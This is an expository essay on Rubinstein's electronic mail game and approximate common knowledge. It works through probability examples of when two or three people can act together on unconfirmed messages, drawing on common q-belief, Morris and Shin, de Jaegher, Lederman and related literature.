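The generals insist on certainty, but Ann is willing to act if she is 80% sure that Bob will. A few confirmations can still be worse than none, even though nine messages in ten arrive, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his electronic mail game.

In this game, an opportunity exists with probability 0.4, and only Ann can see whether it does. If it does, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each of them can see how many messages their own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived. They then decide separately whether to act.

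Rubinstein's players also earn something by staying out together when there is no opportunity. The running example uses the simpler payoffs from Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), where staying out always gives a payoff of 0. A player who acts alone or when there is no opportunity loses 4. The table lists the first few ways the exchange can go.

| What happens | Messages from Ann | Messages from Bob | Probability |
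|---|---|---|---|
| There is no opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ann's first message gets lost | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Bob's first confirmation gets lost | 1 | 1 | 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 |
| Ann's second message gets lost | 2 | 1 | 0.036 × 0.9 = 0.0324 |
| Bob's second confirmation gets lost | 2 | 2 | 0.0324 × 0.9 = 0.0292 |

If Bob has heard nothing, he must be in one of the first two rows. The probability that there is no opportunity is

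0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 0.94,

so he stays out, whatever he thinks Ann would do if there were one.

If Ann has seen an opportunity and received no reply, she must be in the second or third row. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost. The probability that her message got lost is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.036) = 1 / (2 − ε) = 0.53,

and the probability that the reply got lost is 0.47. Her message is the likelier one to have failed because the reply could get lost only if her message had arrived first. In the case with probability 0.53, Bob has heard nothing and stays out. So Ann's confidence that he will act is at most 0.47, well short of 0.8. Acting would lose her at least 1.6 on average, so she stays out.

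Now suppose Bob has received one message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing more. He is in the third or fourth row, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.53 that his confirmation got lost. If it did, Ann has had no reply, and he has already worked out that she then stays out. So he stays out too, even though he knows there is an opportunity and knows that Ann knows it. If Ann has received his confirmation but nothing after that, she assigns a probability of 0.53 to Bob being in the position just described, so she stays out as well. The same reasoning applies to each later row, so both stay out no matter how many confirmations they receive.

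Making the messages more reliable does not help. With a loss probability of 0.001, an exchange that starts would deliver 999 messages on average before one got lost. But someone whose last message went unanswered would still assign probability 0.5003 to that message having been lost, because a lower loss probability makes both explanations of the silence, a lost message and a lost reply, rarer by almost the same factor.

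Silence tells Ann so much only because she expected a reply. Before she starts waiting, she gives probability 0.9 to Bob's having heard. In 81% of cases his reply arrives and she becomes certain. In the other 19% she falls to 0.47. If Bob only bothered to reply to half the messages he received, his silence would be easier to explain, and she would still give him

(0.9 × 0.55) / (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1) = 0.83,

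where 0.55 is the chance that a message which arrived would bring no reply. She could then act without one. So before reading anything into a missing reply, Ann has to ask how likely Bob was to send one if he had heard.

### Delays when acting alone is costly

Morris and Shin use the same payoffs to study the one-minute delay. Ann and Bob each earn 1 for every minute in which both are acting and lose 4 for every minute of acting alone. Ann's message always arrives, either at once or after a minute, with equal probability. They have no shared clock, so each can only plan how long to wait after sending or receiving the message.

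Suppose Ann expects Bob to start five minutes after he receives the message. Five minutes after sending it, she thinks there is an even chance that he has started, so starting then would give her an expected 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 a minute. She waits until the sixth minute, when he is sure to have started. But Bob knows that she plans to start six minutes after sending. Five minutes after receiving the message, he thinks there is an even chance that she has started, so he also waits until the sixth minute. Ann then has a reason to wait until the seventh. No pair of waiting times satisfies them both, and in the only equilibrium neither ever acts. Gonczarowski and Moses's generals avoid this problem because their attack has a fixed time, sundown, and it does not matter who starts preparing first.

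Expecting a message can also damage an understanding that people would have reached without it. In *Communication, timing, and common learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2011), one person, Bob, knows a fact from the beginning, and Ann will discover it for herself on some random day. If they never communicate, both eventually become almost sure that Ann has found out, and each can count on the other being almost sure.

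Now suppose that Ann will send Bob an undated note when she finds out, and that it is equally likely to take one day or two. If she finds out on day 10 and the note arrives on day 11, she can't rule out that it arrived on day 12. If it had, Bob couldn't rule out that she found out on day 11. If she had, she couldn't rule out that it arrived on day 13, and so on up to today, when Bob might still be waiting for a note and wondering whether Ann has found out at all. This chain of possibilities gets longer as time passes. Steiner and Stewart show that the doubts never fade, even though the only message is certain to arrive within two days.

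This happens when communication is *fast*, meaning that Bob's doubts persist for as long as no note comes. Suppose Ann has a 10% chance of finding out each day, and a note she has sent has a 50% chance of arriving each day. After a month, Bob would be 96% sure that she knew if they had no arrangement to write, but only about 20% sure if she had promised to write and nothing had come.

Oddly, the pair would do better if the note might get lost for good. If no note arrived, Bob would eventually assume it had been lost and conclude that Ann had learned the fact. This works only if Bob already knows the fact himself. If he can learn it only from Ann, as in the electronic mail game, undated messages with uncertain delays always prevent approximate common knowledge.

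Writing the date on each message removes the chain of doubts about timing. When Bob reads "day 10" on the note, he knows that by day 12 Ann will be sure it has arrived. Steiner and Stewart prove that dated messages lead to approximate common knowledge if the number of messages is fixed and each is certain to arrive eventually.

If confirmations continue forever, the result depends on how common very long delays are. When they are rare enough, a long silence is more likely to come from two shorter delays, one to Ann's message and one to the reply, than from a single enormous one, so Ann becomes confident that her message arrived. When very long delays are fairly common, she keeps doubting, and the refusal to act spreads from message to message, as in Rubinstein's game. This happens even if every message contains everything its sender knows.

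### Fewer confirmations

The result of the electronic mail game depends on several assumptions, and economists have found that dropping one of these assumptions often lets Ann and Bob act together. In each of the games below, staying out whatever happens is still an equilibrium, as it was on the bus, but there is also an equilibrium in which they act.

Morris and Shin drop the automatic replies. If Ann sends a single message and both know that Bob will not confirm it, she remains 90% confident that he has heard, so she acts. Once Bob has the message, he is certain that she will act, so he acts too. They act together on 90% of their opportunities, compared with none in the game with endless confirmations. Ann sometimes acts alone, which the generals would not have accepted.

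A limit on the number of messages also ends the spread of refusals, because nobody waits for a reply to the last one. But each person will then act only after receiving every message they could have received (de Jaegher 2007, *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*). The table shows the effect in the running example, ignoring the cost of sending messages. The gains are averages for each opportunity that arises.

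| Messages in a full exchange | Chance that both act | Ann's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann's message) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 (and Bob's confirmation) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Whoever sends the last message risks acting alone, so Ann prefers that Bob confirm, and Bob would rather not. Both do worse with three messages than with one, and worse with four than with two.

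Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (2001) let the players choose whether to send messages and whether to look out for them, with each activity slightly reducing a player's payoff. The players then no longer have to exchange messages endlessly, and in some equilibria Ann's message is enough, or her message and one confirmation. But de Jaegher, restating their game, shows that much longer exchanges remain possible if messages reduce payoffs only a little. If Bob will act only after five messages, Ann has to send the fifth, and if she plans to send it, he is right to wait for it.

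In both Rubinstein's game and this one, a confirmation proves that the earlier message arrived. De Jaegher drops that assumption, since people often say "OK" without having heard. Suppose Ann and Bob expect a long exchange. Ann sees an opportunity and writes to Bob, but hears nothing back, so she stops writing. Later, she receives a message from Bob confirming one she never sent.

For the long exchange to survive, Ann has to deter such bluffs by staying out. She also has to answer Bob as usual, because if she didn't, he would stay out too and avoid the loss. But once she has decided to stay out, she has no reason to pay for another message. Her threat is therefore empty, which rules out exchanges of more than four messages.

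De Jaegher's second argument also rules out exchanges of three and four messages. A person who means to stay out gains nothing by paying for an extra message. So if Bob receives a confirmation of something he never sent, he should take it as a sign that Ann means to act and hopes that he will too. If he responds by acting, she no longer needs to wait for his confirmation before writing again, and the longer exchange cannot be sustained. The two arguments together leave only Ann's message alone, or her message and one confirmation.

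Contract law has a rule with a similar effect. Under the postal rule, someone who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as she posts the letter, whether or not she hears that it arrived. De Jaegher suggests that the rule reflects a fear that the parties would otherwise keep demanding acknowledgements and never have a valid contract.

### Other evidence and other starting points

Two of Rubinstein's assumptions concern the channel. One is that messages in both directions are equally likely to get lost. If Ann's messages failed 2% of the time and Bob's 10% of the time, a missing reply would usually mean that the reply had got lost, with probability

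(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83.

Ann could then act when she saw an opportunity, and Bob when he received her message. If the rates were reversed, Ann would need a confirmation before acting. But Bob, having sent one, would be 83% sure it had arrived and could act without hearing more. The refusal to act spreads only if each person's refusal can lead the other to refuse.

The other assumption is that the news starts with Ann or Bob. Suppose instead that a mediator sees the opportunity and writes to each of them separately, and neither confirms. Whoever receives a message believes with probability 0.9 that the other received one too, and acts. In the running example, this works for any loss probability up to 0.2, although neither ever knows that the other has heard.

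In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) drop the assumption that a person's only evidence is the messages she receives. A general might watch his messenger cross the first valley safely, or see from a distance that someone has entered the other camp. Either observation would raise his confidence that the message arrived, without proving it.

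In the running example, suppose that Ann always sees some sign when her message reaches Bob, and sees it by mistake 5% of the time when it does not. If she gets no reply but sees the sign, the probability that Bob has heard is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.95.

So she acts on the sign, and Bob, who knows she will have seen it, acts on the message. Her confidence would stay at 0.8 or higher even if mistaken signs occurred up to 22% of the time.

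Grafenhofer and Kuhle's model gives both players a signal of how many messages the other has received, and the signal is sometimes one too high. When these errors are rare, the players can act together. They do best if one relies mainly on the messages and the other mainly on the signal, and they miss more opportunities if both wait for the same amount of each. Relying on different evidence helps each predict the other. If Bob acts whenever he has received enough messages, Ann can use her signal of how many he has received to predict whether he will act. More precise information lets the players act together here, but in Rubinstein's game they refuse to act even when their information becomes more precise.

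### Promises, shared losses and other people's reasoning

The remaining assumptions concern Ann and Bob. Morris and Shin attribute the refusal to act to two of them in combination. The first is that each decides only after seeing how the exchange went. If they could commit in advance, Ann to acting on any opportunity and Bob to acting on any message, she would gain 0.5 per opportunity and he would gain 0.9. Without that commitment, the rule fails because Ann would rather not act when she gets no reply, and Bob knows this.

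The second is that Ann loses nothing when Bob acts alone. Suppose instead that both lose 4 whenever either acts alone. Staying out is then also risky, so the confidence threshold falls from 0.8 to 4/9, or about 0.44. Ann's 0.47 is now enough for her to act without a reply, as long as she expects Bob to act on her message. Sharing the loss from a failed attempt can therefore let people act despite a silence that would otherwise stop them.

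Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, questions the less obvious assumption that both people's rationality is common knowledge. Refusal spreads only if Ann is sure that Bob will reason correctly, that he expects her to, and so on for as many steps as there have been messages. Lederman finds it absurd that generals who had exchanged seventeen messages should still refuse to attack. He imagines a general who has just received his fourth message and knows that the other has received three. This general knows exactly which level of knowledge is missing, but he reasons that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he attacks too.

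Lederman backs this up with models in which both generals attack rationally without commonly believing that they will. In these models, the generals may believe each other rational to any finite number of levels. One could object that the paradox returns if the story stipulates common belief in rationality. Lederman answers that people can be rational without all believing this of one another, so the stipulation describes a special kind of person and does not show that attacking is irrational.

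His argument would allow Ann to act after a few confirmations if she is at least 80% sure that Bob is the kind of person who would. But she cannot tell from it how many confirmations Bob would want, and if she acts after three while he is waiting for four, she acts alone.

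## Judging whether a belief is strong enough to act on

After Ann sent one message and heard nothing back, her confidence that Bob had heard it was 0.9 if he never confirmed messages and 0.47 if his computer always did. But she needs to be 0.8 confident that he will *act*, and Bob needs the same confidence about her, so each seems to need to know the other's decision first. Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989) avoids this circularity by defining a kind of shared belief that Ann can test for from the probabilities of certain events, without first working out what Bob will choose.

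### Common q-belief

A fact is common q-belief in a group if everyone q-believes it, everyone q-believes that everyone q-believes it, and so on. Nobody could check all these conditions, so Monderer and Samet gave an equivalent definition that does not require an endless list.

An event is *self-sustaining* at q if, whenever it happens, everyone q-believes that it has happened. A fact is common q-belief if some self-sustaining event has happened, and everyone q-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

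One event can replace the whole list because the same reasoning applies at every level. Whenever the event happens, everyone q-believes the fact and also gives the event a probability of at least q. Everyone therefore gives a probability of at least q to everyone q-believing the fact. This too is true whenever the event happens, so everyone q-believes it too, and so on up the list. With q = 1, a self-sustaining event is a public event, like Ann's and Bob's eyes meeting on the bus. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) proves a general version of the equivalence that covers information with a continuous range of values, such as the exact time at which a message arrived.

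Suppose Ann sends Bob a single message about an opportunity, and both know that he will not confirm it. If the message arrives, Bob is certain that it did, and Ann, who cannot see whether it did, gives its arrival a probability of 0.9. The event that the message arrives is therefore self-sustaining at 0.9. Both are certain of the opportunity whenever this event happens, so the opportunity is then common 0.9-belief, which clears the threshold of 0.8. Ann's 90% confidence that the message arrived is enough for her to act.

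The definition requires everyone to believe something about *everyone* at each level, which is more demanding than it looks. Morris shows this with six equally likely states, which can stand for the faces of a die. Ann learns which of the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the number rolled. Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The die shows 3, and the fact in question is that it shows 3 or less.

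Ann is certain of this fact, and Bob gives it a probability of 2/3. Ann is certain that Bob 0.6-believes it, and Bob gives a probability of 2/3 to Ann 0.6-believing it. Every longer chain of the form "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes" also holds at 0.6. Yet the fact is not common 0.6-belief. They *both* 0.6-believe it only if the die shows one or three. If it showed one, Ann could not rule out a two, so she would give a probability of only 1/2 to their both 0.6-believing it. They therefore both 0.6-believe that they both 0.6-believe it only if the die shows three, and Bob gives a three a probability of only 1/3.

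Morris uses the term iterated p-belief for the weaker condition that each chain holds separately. He constructs a game in which acting together gains each player 9 and acting alone loses 10, so the threshold for acting is 10/19, or about 0.53. Even at a probability of 0.999, every chain about the payoffs is almost certain to hold, yet neither player ever acts. Ann and Bob are unlikely to meet this exact case, since his construction has about 5 × 10^13213 states, but it shows that Ann should not judge a shared belief by testing one chain at a time.

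### Many levels of knowledge or one strong belief

*Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020) describes two ways theorists tried to make common knowledge more realistic. One was to keep only a large finite number of levels. This failed because in games like Rubinstein's, people with any finite number of levels behave quite differently from people with common knowledge. Monderer and Samet instead kept every level but required only that people believe each one with probability at least q. They proved that if q is close to 1, people with common q-belief behave approximately as they would with common knowledge.

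The amount by which two people can disagree shows how closely common q-belief approximates common knowledge. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event. Monderer and Samet proved that the two probabilities must be close if they are common q-belief. Morris gives the limit on the difference as 2 × (1 − q), so the probabilities can differ by at most 0.2 if they are common 0.9-belief and 0.02 if they are common 0.99-belief.

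Morris proves that q only has to reach the threshold for joint action and does not need to be near 1. Suppose Ann stays out if there is no opportunity, and Bob stays out if he has not heard of one. Then there is an equilibrium where each acts whenever they 0.8-believe that the opportunity, and Bob's having heard of it, are common 0.8-belief. Whenever this common belief exists, both 0.8-believe that it does, so both act. Anyone who gives it a probability of 0.8 can therefore be at least 80% confident that the other will act. If Ann and Bob also have common knowledge that they are both rational, neither will act in any other case.

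This explains why the endless exchange of confirmations failed. An event that makes the opportunity common belief cannot include the case where there is no opportunity, because Ann would know. It must therefore have an earliest case, the one with the fewest delivered messages. In that case, either Ann or Bob cannot rule out that the exchange stopped one message sooner, which would put them outside the event. As the previous section worked out, the person in this position gives the earlier stop a probability of 0.53, which leaves at most

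(1 − ε) / (2 − ε) = 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47

for the event. (If the earliest case is the one where Ann's first message got lost, Bob gives it only 0.06.) The same limit applies wherever the event begins, so no number of delivered messages can make the opportunity common q-belief for any q above 0.47.

| | One message, no reply expected | Endless confirmations, 20 messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of knowledge that there is an opportunity | 1 | 20 |
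| Strongest common q-belief that there is one | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Can Ann and Bob act at a threshold of 0.8? | Yes | No |

Having many levels of knowledge is thus quite different from having a strong shared belief. After one message, Ann does not know that Bob knows of the opportunity, so even the second level of knowledge fails, but every level of 0.9-belief holds. Better technology widens the gap, because the common belief from a single message rises towards 1 as the loss probability falls towards zero, while the common belief from the endless exchange never exceeds one half.

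Morris concludes that better information can weaken common belief. In his example, two people who know only that an event is very likely have strong common belief in it. If each then gets some accurate information about what happened, arranged like the message counts in Rubinstein's game, the event is no longer common q-belief for any q of one half or more.

Ann can use extra messages better by sending copies of the first one. If she sends two copies and each has an independent 0.1 chance of getting lost, Bob hears with probability 0.99. If no reply is expected, the opportunity is common 0.99-belief whenever he hears. Ignoring the cost of sending, Ann gains 0.95 on average per opportunity and Bob gains 0.99, compared with 0.81 and 0.45 when the second message was a confirmation from Bob.

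### A checklist for acting

Ann can apply all this in three steps:

1. **Find a self-sustaining event.** She looks for something that, if it happened, would leave both of them informed and fairly sure that it had happened. "We have both received the message" is usually a good place to start.
2. **Find the weakest belief within it.** She goes through every position that she or Bob could be in if the event happened, and takes the lowest probability that either of them would give to it.
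3. **Compare that probability with L/(L + M).** If it is high enough, she acts, provided that she also gives the event at least that probability herself. If it is too low, she drops the cases where the weakest belief occurs and returns to step 2 with what remains. If nothing remains, she stays out.

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) turned this search into an algorithm that works for two people and any finite number of states. It starts with all the states and repeatedly removes those where someone's belief is weakest. It stops when Ann can rule out every remaining state, and the answer is the last weakest belief before that point. With one message, it first removes "no opportunity", where Ann gives the opportunity no chance. It then removes "message lost", where Bob would give it only 0.06. That leaves "message arrived", where the weakest belief is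 Ann's 0.9.

The checklist also works for messages from someone else. Recall the organiser who writes to all ten people on her list with probability 0.2, and otherwise to one person chosen at random. Ann receives a message about something that only she and Bob need to do, and it would look the same in either case. Each of them, on receiving it, assigns probability 0.64 to the other having it too. This is the weakest belief either of them holds when both have the message, and it is too low for Ann to act, so she stays out. If the message listed all ten recipients, the probability would be 0.9 and she could act.

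Ann could easily make a mistake by relying only on her own confidence that Bob has heard. Suppose two organisers share the list, each decides independently whom to tell, and Ann hears from both. She is 87% sure that Bob has heard, which is above the threshold. But if Bob has heard from only one organiser, he is only 69% sure that Ann has heard, which is below the threshold, so he stays out. Ann therefore needs to consider the probability that Bob has heard from both organisers. This is only 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, so she should stay out too.

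If the threshold is below one half, two people can sometimes skip the search. Morris cites a result about events that combine something each person can observe for themselves, such as "Ann has heard and Bob has heard". If the event had a prior probability of 1 − x, the probability that it will be common q-belief is at least

1 − x × (1 − q) / (1 − 2q).

When Ann and Bob shared the losses from a failed attempt, their threshold was 4/9, which makes the fraction 5. So if there is a 98% chance that both hear, they have a strong enough common belief at least 90% of the time, however their evidence about each other is arranged. The formula gives no such guarantee when the threshold is one half or more.

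Passing the test means that acting together is an equilibrium, but Ann and Bob must still expect each other to choose it. Ann's message can help create that expectation. If she writes "I will be there at noon" and Bob believes her, he wants to be there too, and Ann, expecting him to come, wants to keep her word.

### People who reason only a few steps

The explanation so far assumes that Ann and Bob can follow an argument through any number of steps. Some theorists think this assumption creates the paradox of the endless exchange, and that real people avoid the paradox because they reason more roughly.

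Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, supposes that players sometimes lose count. He notes that people under stress may confuse 1,389 with 1,394, but would not confuse either with 10,394. In the running example, suppose Bob can tell exactly how many messages he has received, except that three, four, five and six all look the same to him. If he has received three, Ann may still be waiting for his third confirmation, in which case she will stay out. In every other case, she has received it and can be sure that his count is in the blurred range or beyond it. Bob gives the case where she stays out a probability of 0.18, so he is 82% confident that she will act, and they can act together. If he confused only three of these numbers, his confidence would be 0.79, just too low. If he stopped counting at five, it would be 0.9, the same as with a single message.

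The lapse affects Bob's choice even after it ends. If he has received exactly seven messages and knows it, he can now act, although he would not in Rubinstein's game. Dulleck shows that if even one player is increasingly likely to lose track as the numbers grow, and both expect this, they act once the exchange is long enough. Their average gain approaches what they would earn with common knowledge as messages become more reliable. But it matters which message counts a player confuses. If Bob's only lapse is that he pays no attention until several messages have arrived, he cannot tell a short exchange from no opportunity, and the pair never act.

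Dulleck's approach fits with approximate common knowledge, though he presents it as an alternative. Once Bob loses count, he no longer makes the distinctions that kept the endless exchange from containing a strong self-sustaining event. In the example above, "Bob has received at least three messages and Ann has his third confirmation" is self-sustaining at 0.82.

Other models limit the depth of a person's reasoning instead of her attention. In the version that Krafft and colleagues describe, a player at depth 0 acts whenever she is confident enough that there is an opportunity, as if she could decide for both. A player at depth 1 does what is best against someone at depth 0, a player at depth 2 does what is best against someone at depth 1, and so on. Lederman credits Tomasz Strzalecki (2014) with applying such models to the electronic mail game. In the running example, these models give the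 following rules for the endless exchange.

| Depth of reasoning | Ann acts once she has received | Bob acts once he has received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confirmation | 1 message |
| 1 | 1 confirmation | 1 message |
| 2 | 1 confirmation | 2 messages |
| 3 | 2 confirmations | 2 messages |
| 4 | 2 confirmations | 3 messages |

If Ann and Bob reason without limit, they will not act however many confirmations arrive. If they stop after a few steps, they will act once enough have arrived, and each extra step of reasoning makes one of them wait for one more message. On the limited-depth account, a person who reasons two steps ahead should also treat a fairly long exchange much like a public announcement, because the two differ only at levels of belief she doesn't consider. On the common-belief account, the difference remains however long the exchange is. A single unconfirmed message cannot distinguish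 between the two accounts, because everyone acts on it, however many steps they reason.

Lederman's own models put no limit on depth. They start from a player who acts too readily, and other players may then act because they think they are facing one. In his worked example, which also uses a loss probability of 0.1, Bob has received one message. He gives a probability of 0.6 to Ann being the reckless type who acts without a confirmation. Otherwise she will act only if she has received his confirmation, which is 0.47 likely. His total confidence is

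0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.79.

In Lederman's game, the loss from acting alone is only twice the gain from success, so the threshold is 0.67 and Bob acts. At the running example's threshold of 0.8, he would need to be at least 62% sure that Ann was reckless, which is a lot to assume about a colleague. Even without that belief, Bob can act after a longer exchange if he thinks Ann believes he is reckless, or if he thinks she believes that he believes she is reckless.

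### Whether people have common knowledge, or need it

Some sceptics say that people never have common knowledge. Their simplest argument is that any doubt about what another person knows rules it out, and real channels always leave some doubt. Even at a public announcement, someone in the front row may be daydreaming.

Common q-belief is a good answer to this argument because it allows doubts of up to 1 − q. In the running example, Ann needs only a channel that works 80% of the time and an understanding that Bob will not reply, rather than a public event. People who say that a notice "makes it common knowledge" that a meeting has moved could usually say instead that it creates strong common belief, without having to change anything they do.

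Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, gives a different answer that does not use probabilities. He holds that believing something, for the purposes of a decision, means taking it for granted, and that what people take for granted depends on the risk. He normally believes that his accountant has received his emails. If he realises that a missing email would mean a large fine, he stops believing that it arrived and asks for an acknowledgement. If the deadline is then postponed, he believes it again, though he has learned nothing new about the email.

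Thomason thinks common belief also forms by default. Each person supposes that the others suppose what she does, unless there is a sign that something is abnormal, such as a puzzled look. Nobody has to check each level of belief, and such a sign can undo the supposition at any point.

Thomason acknowledges that probability and expected utility could also explain the accountant example, and the running example shows how. If the loss from acting alone rose from 4 to 19, the threshold for acting would rise to 0.95, and a message that arrives nine times in ten would no longer be enough. The probabilistic account lets Ann calculate when that happens, but Thomason's account is closer to how people usually think, since few work out the chance that an email arrived.

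*Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) gives an argument that is harder to answer. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024) summarises it with an example in which two ideally rational people have a clear view of a sailboat with a three-metre mast. It seems obvious that they have common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre. But people's eyes differ slightly. If the mast looks three metres tall to one of them, then for all she knows it looks a centimetre shorter to the other. If it did, then for all he knew, it would look another centimetre shorter to her. After two hundred such steps, the chain reaches a mast that looks only one metre tall, so they do not have common knowledge that it is taller than one metre.

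Sbardolini notes that the argument can be adapted to probabilistic common belief, so replacing "knows" with "q-believes" is not enough to escape it, for the same reason as in the endless exchange. Suppose the event is that the mast looks at least two metres tall to both people. If all heights are about equally likely, someone to whom it looks exactly two metres tall thinks there is only about an even chance that it looks at least as tall to the other, so the event is self-sustaining only for q up to about one half.

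The argument depends on an unbroken series of cases between three metres and one. The philosopher Daniel Immerman, whose reply Sbardolini also reports, objects that people sometimes know that things could not have looked different. If every boat in the harbour has a mast of either half a metre or three metres, and nobody misjudges a height by more than ten centimetres, the series breaks between those two heights and the tall mast is common knowledge. Ann's single message has a similar gap, since it either arrives or does not. So for someone deciding whether to act, it matters whether a gradual series of cases connects her own situation to ones in which others would hold back.

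Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people lack common knowledge, but he keeps the theories that use it. He thinks these theories describe ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. He disagrees with the many philosophers who regard common knowledge as a convenient simplification, like a frictionless plane. He argues that a real surface behaves more like a frictionless one as it gets smoother, whereas players in the electronic mail game get no closer to acting as their levels of knowledge increase. He instead compares common knowledge to the assumption, in theories of boiling, that water has infinitely many molecules.

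He is right about adding levels, but Monderer and Samet show that if people have every level of belief, their behaviour approaches what it would be with common knowledge as q rises towards 1. The comparison with a frictionless plane is therefore fair for a single message that becomes more and more reliable, but not for a lengthening chain of replies.

Even if people could have common knowledge, they might not need it. Lederman quotes a textbook that calls it "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, he answers that the theorems prove only that *if* people have common knowledge of their rationality and some other background facts, they will act together only if they have common knowledge that they will. In the generals' case, "rational" means that a general attacks only if he fully believes that the other will, whereas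 Ann needs only 80% confidence. Since it seems sensible for the generals to attack after seventeen messages, Lederman concludes that one of the background assumptions is false.

Lederman counts an action as rational, in the sense he needs, if it is "sensible", meaning that it makes sense or that one can explain it. Thomason's best reply is that carelessness and wishful thinking also explain what people do, and nobody would call them rational. A general who attacks because seventeen messages feel like enough might be making an understandable mistake. The objection weakens Lederman's case that attacking is rational, but it doesn't restore the textbook's claim, because Ann and Bob can act rationally on one unconfirmed message without common knowledge of anything it reports.

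## Adding more people and more routes

With two people, the news can reach Bob only from Ann, and only Bob can tell her that it did. With a third person, the news can also reach Bob by another route, and someone else can tell Ann what he has heard. Suppose Ann needs both Bob and Clare, with the same payoffs as before. If Ann writes once to each and nobody replies, both messages arrive with probability 0.81. That is just above the threshold of 0.8, so she acts, but she gains only 0.05 on average per opportunity. If she also needed Daniel, the probability that all three messages arrive would be 0.73, and she would not act.

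### Who needs which message

The economist Kris de Jaegher (2007), in *Communication Networks in the N-Player Electronic Mail Game*, lets people forward the news for a fixed number of stages before they decide. His smallest example has three people and two stages. At stage 1, Ann writes to Bob and Clare. At stage 2, anyone who has heard forwards the message to both others. A message back to Ann serves as a confirmation, and each message shows the route it took. At most six messages can arrive, and each has the usual 0.1 chance of getting lost.

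One equilibrium of this game relies entirely on Bob.

| Person | Acts on receiving | Can do without | Confidence that both others will act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob's confirmation | Clare's confirmation | 0.9 |
| Bob | Ann's message | Any word from Clare | 0.81 |
| Clare | Ann's news, forwarded by Bob | Ann's own message | 0.9 |

Suppose Ann hears from Bob but not from Clare. Judging only by Clare's silence, Ann would think it slightly more likely than not that her message to Clare was lost, just as she did with Bob in the two-person game. But Bob's confirmation shows that he has the news, so he has also written to Clare. His message reaches her nine times in ten, and she acts on it, so her silence towards Ann no longer matters.

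If Bob's confirmation is missing, Ann stays out, because there is a 0.53 chance that he never heard. Clare also stays out if she hears from Ann but not from Bob. Even though Ann saw the opportunity, everyone is waiting for Bob's word, so Clare must wait for it too.

With a third stage, Clare can vouch for Bob. If his confirmation to Ann gets lost but his copy reaches Clare, she forwards it to Ann. The route listed at the bottom of the message runs from Ann to Bob to Clare, so Ann knows that Bob heard, as surely as if his own reply had arrived. The three can then agree to rely on this route instead of Bob's reply to Ann. Clare acts when she hears from Bob, and Ann and Bob act when Clare tells them she heard from him.

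Nobody can confirm a message that arrives at the last stage, because no time is left. De Jaegher therefore finds that if people need to have received a message at the second-to-last stage, everyone else needs to receive confirmation of it at the last stage. The two-person game with a deadline works the same way, except that the only route runs back and forth between Ann and Bob, so they need every message.

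### Acting on any recent message

Relying on Bob wastes half the messages. The three can do better if each acts on any message that arrives in either of the last two stages, whoever sent it. In the two-stage example, Bob and Clare act if they hear from anyone, and Ann acts if at least one of them replies. The table shows how confident each would be.

| Position | Confidence that both others will act |
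|---|---|
| Ann, with replies from both | 1 |
| Ann, with a reply from Clare only | 0.95 |
| Ann, with no reply | 0.67 |
| Bob, with messages from Ann and Clare | 0.99 |
| Bob, with Ann's message only | 0.90 |
| Bob, with Clare's copy only | 0.90 |
| Bob, with nothing | Under 0.01 |

When only Clare replies, Ann still puts the probability that her message to Bob was lost at 0.53. But Clare has also written to Bob, so he lacks the news only if both messages were lost, which has probability 0.53 × 0.1, or about 0.05. Ann therefore gives probability 0.95 to Bob having the news, compared with 0.47 after the same silence from Bob in the two-person game.

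Everyone the rule tells to act is above 0.8, and everyone it tells to stay out is below it, so the rule is an equilibrium. All three act on 95% of opportunities, against 81% when Ann wrote once and nobody replied. Ann's average gain rises from 0.05 to 0.88, and Bob's and Clare's from 0.45 to 0.81. In *"Need to Know" Versus "Spread the Word"* (2008), De Jaegher analyzes the same case and calculates a 93% chance of joint action. He counts only the cases in which one person's messages reach both of the others, which leaves out some where Ann hears from one of the others and both have already heard from her.

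People can follow the rule without remembering much. De Jaegher points out that it still works if they cannot keep track of routes and only count the messages that arrive at each stage. He calls this acting on "hearsay".

Adding stages now helps, though it hurts under any rule that requires particular messages. The table shows the chance that all three have what they need.

| Stages | Messages the three could send | Any recent message is enough | One agreed route | Every message |
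|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

De Jaegher lists the 53% case as an equilibrium with the running example's payoffs and loss probability, but his own condition rules it out. Even after receiving every message he could, Bob would be only 0.9³ = 73% sure that the other three had arrived. If people insisted on all six messages, nobody would act unless the loss probability were about 7% or less.

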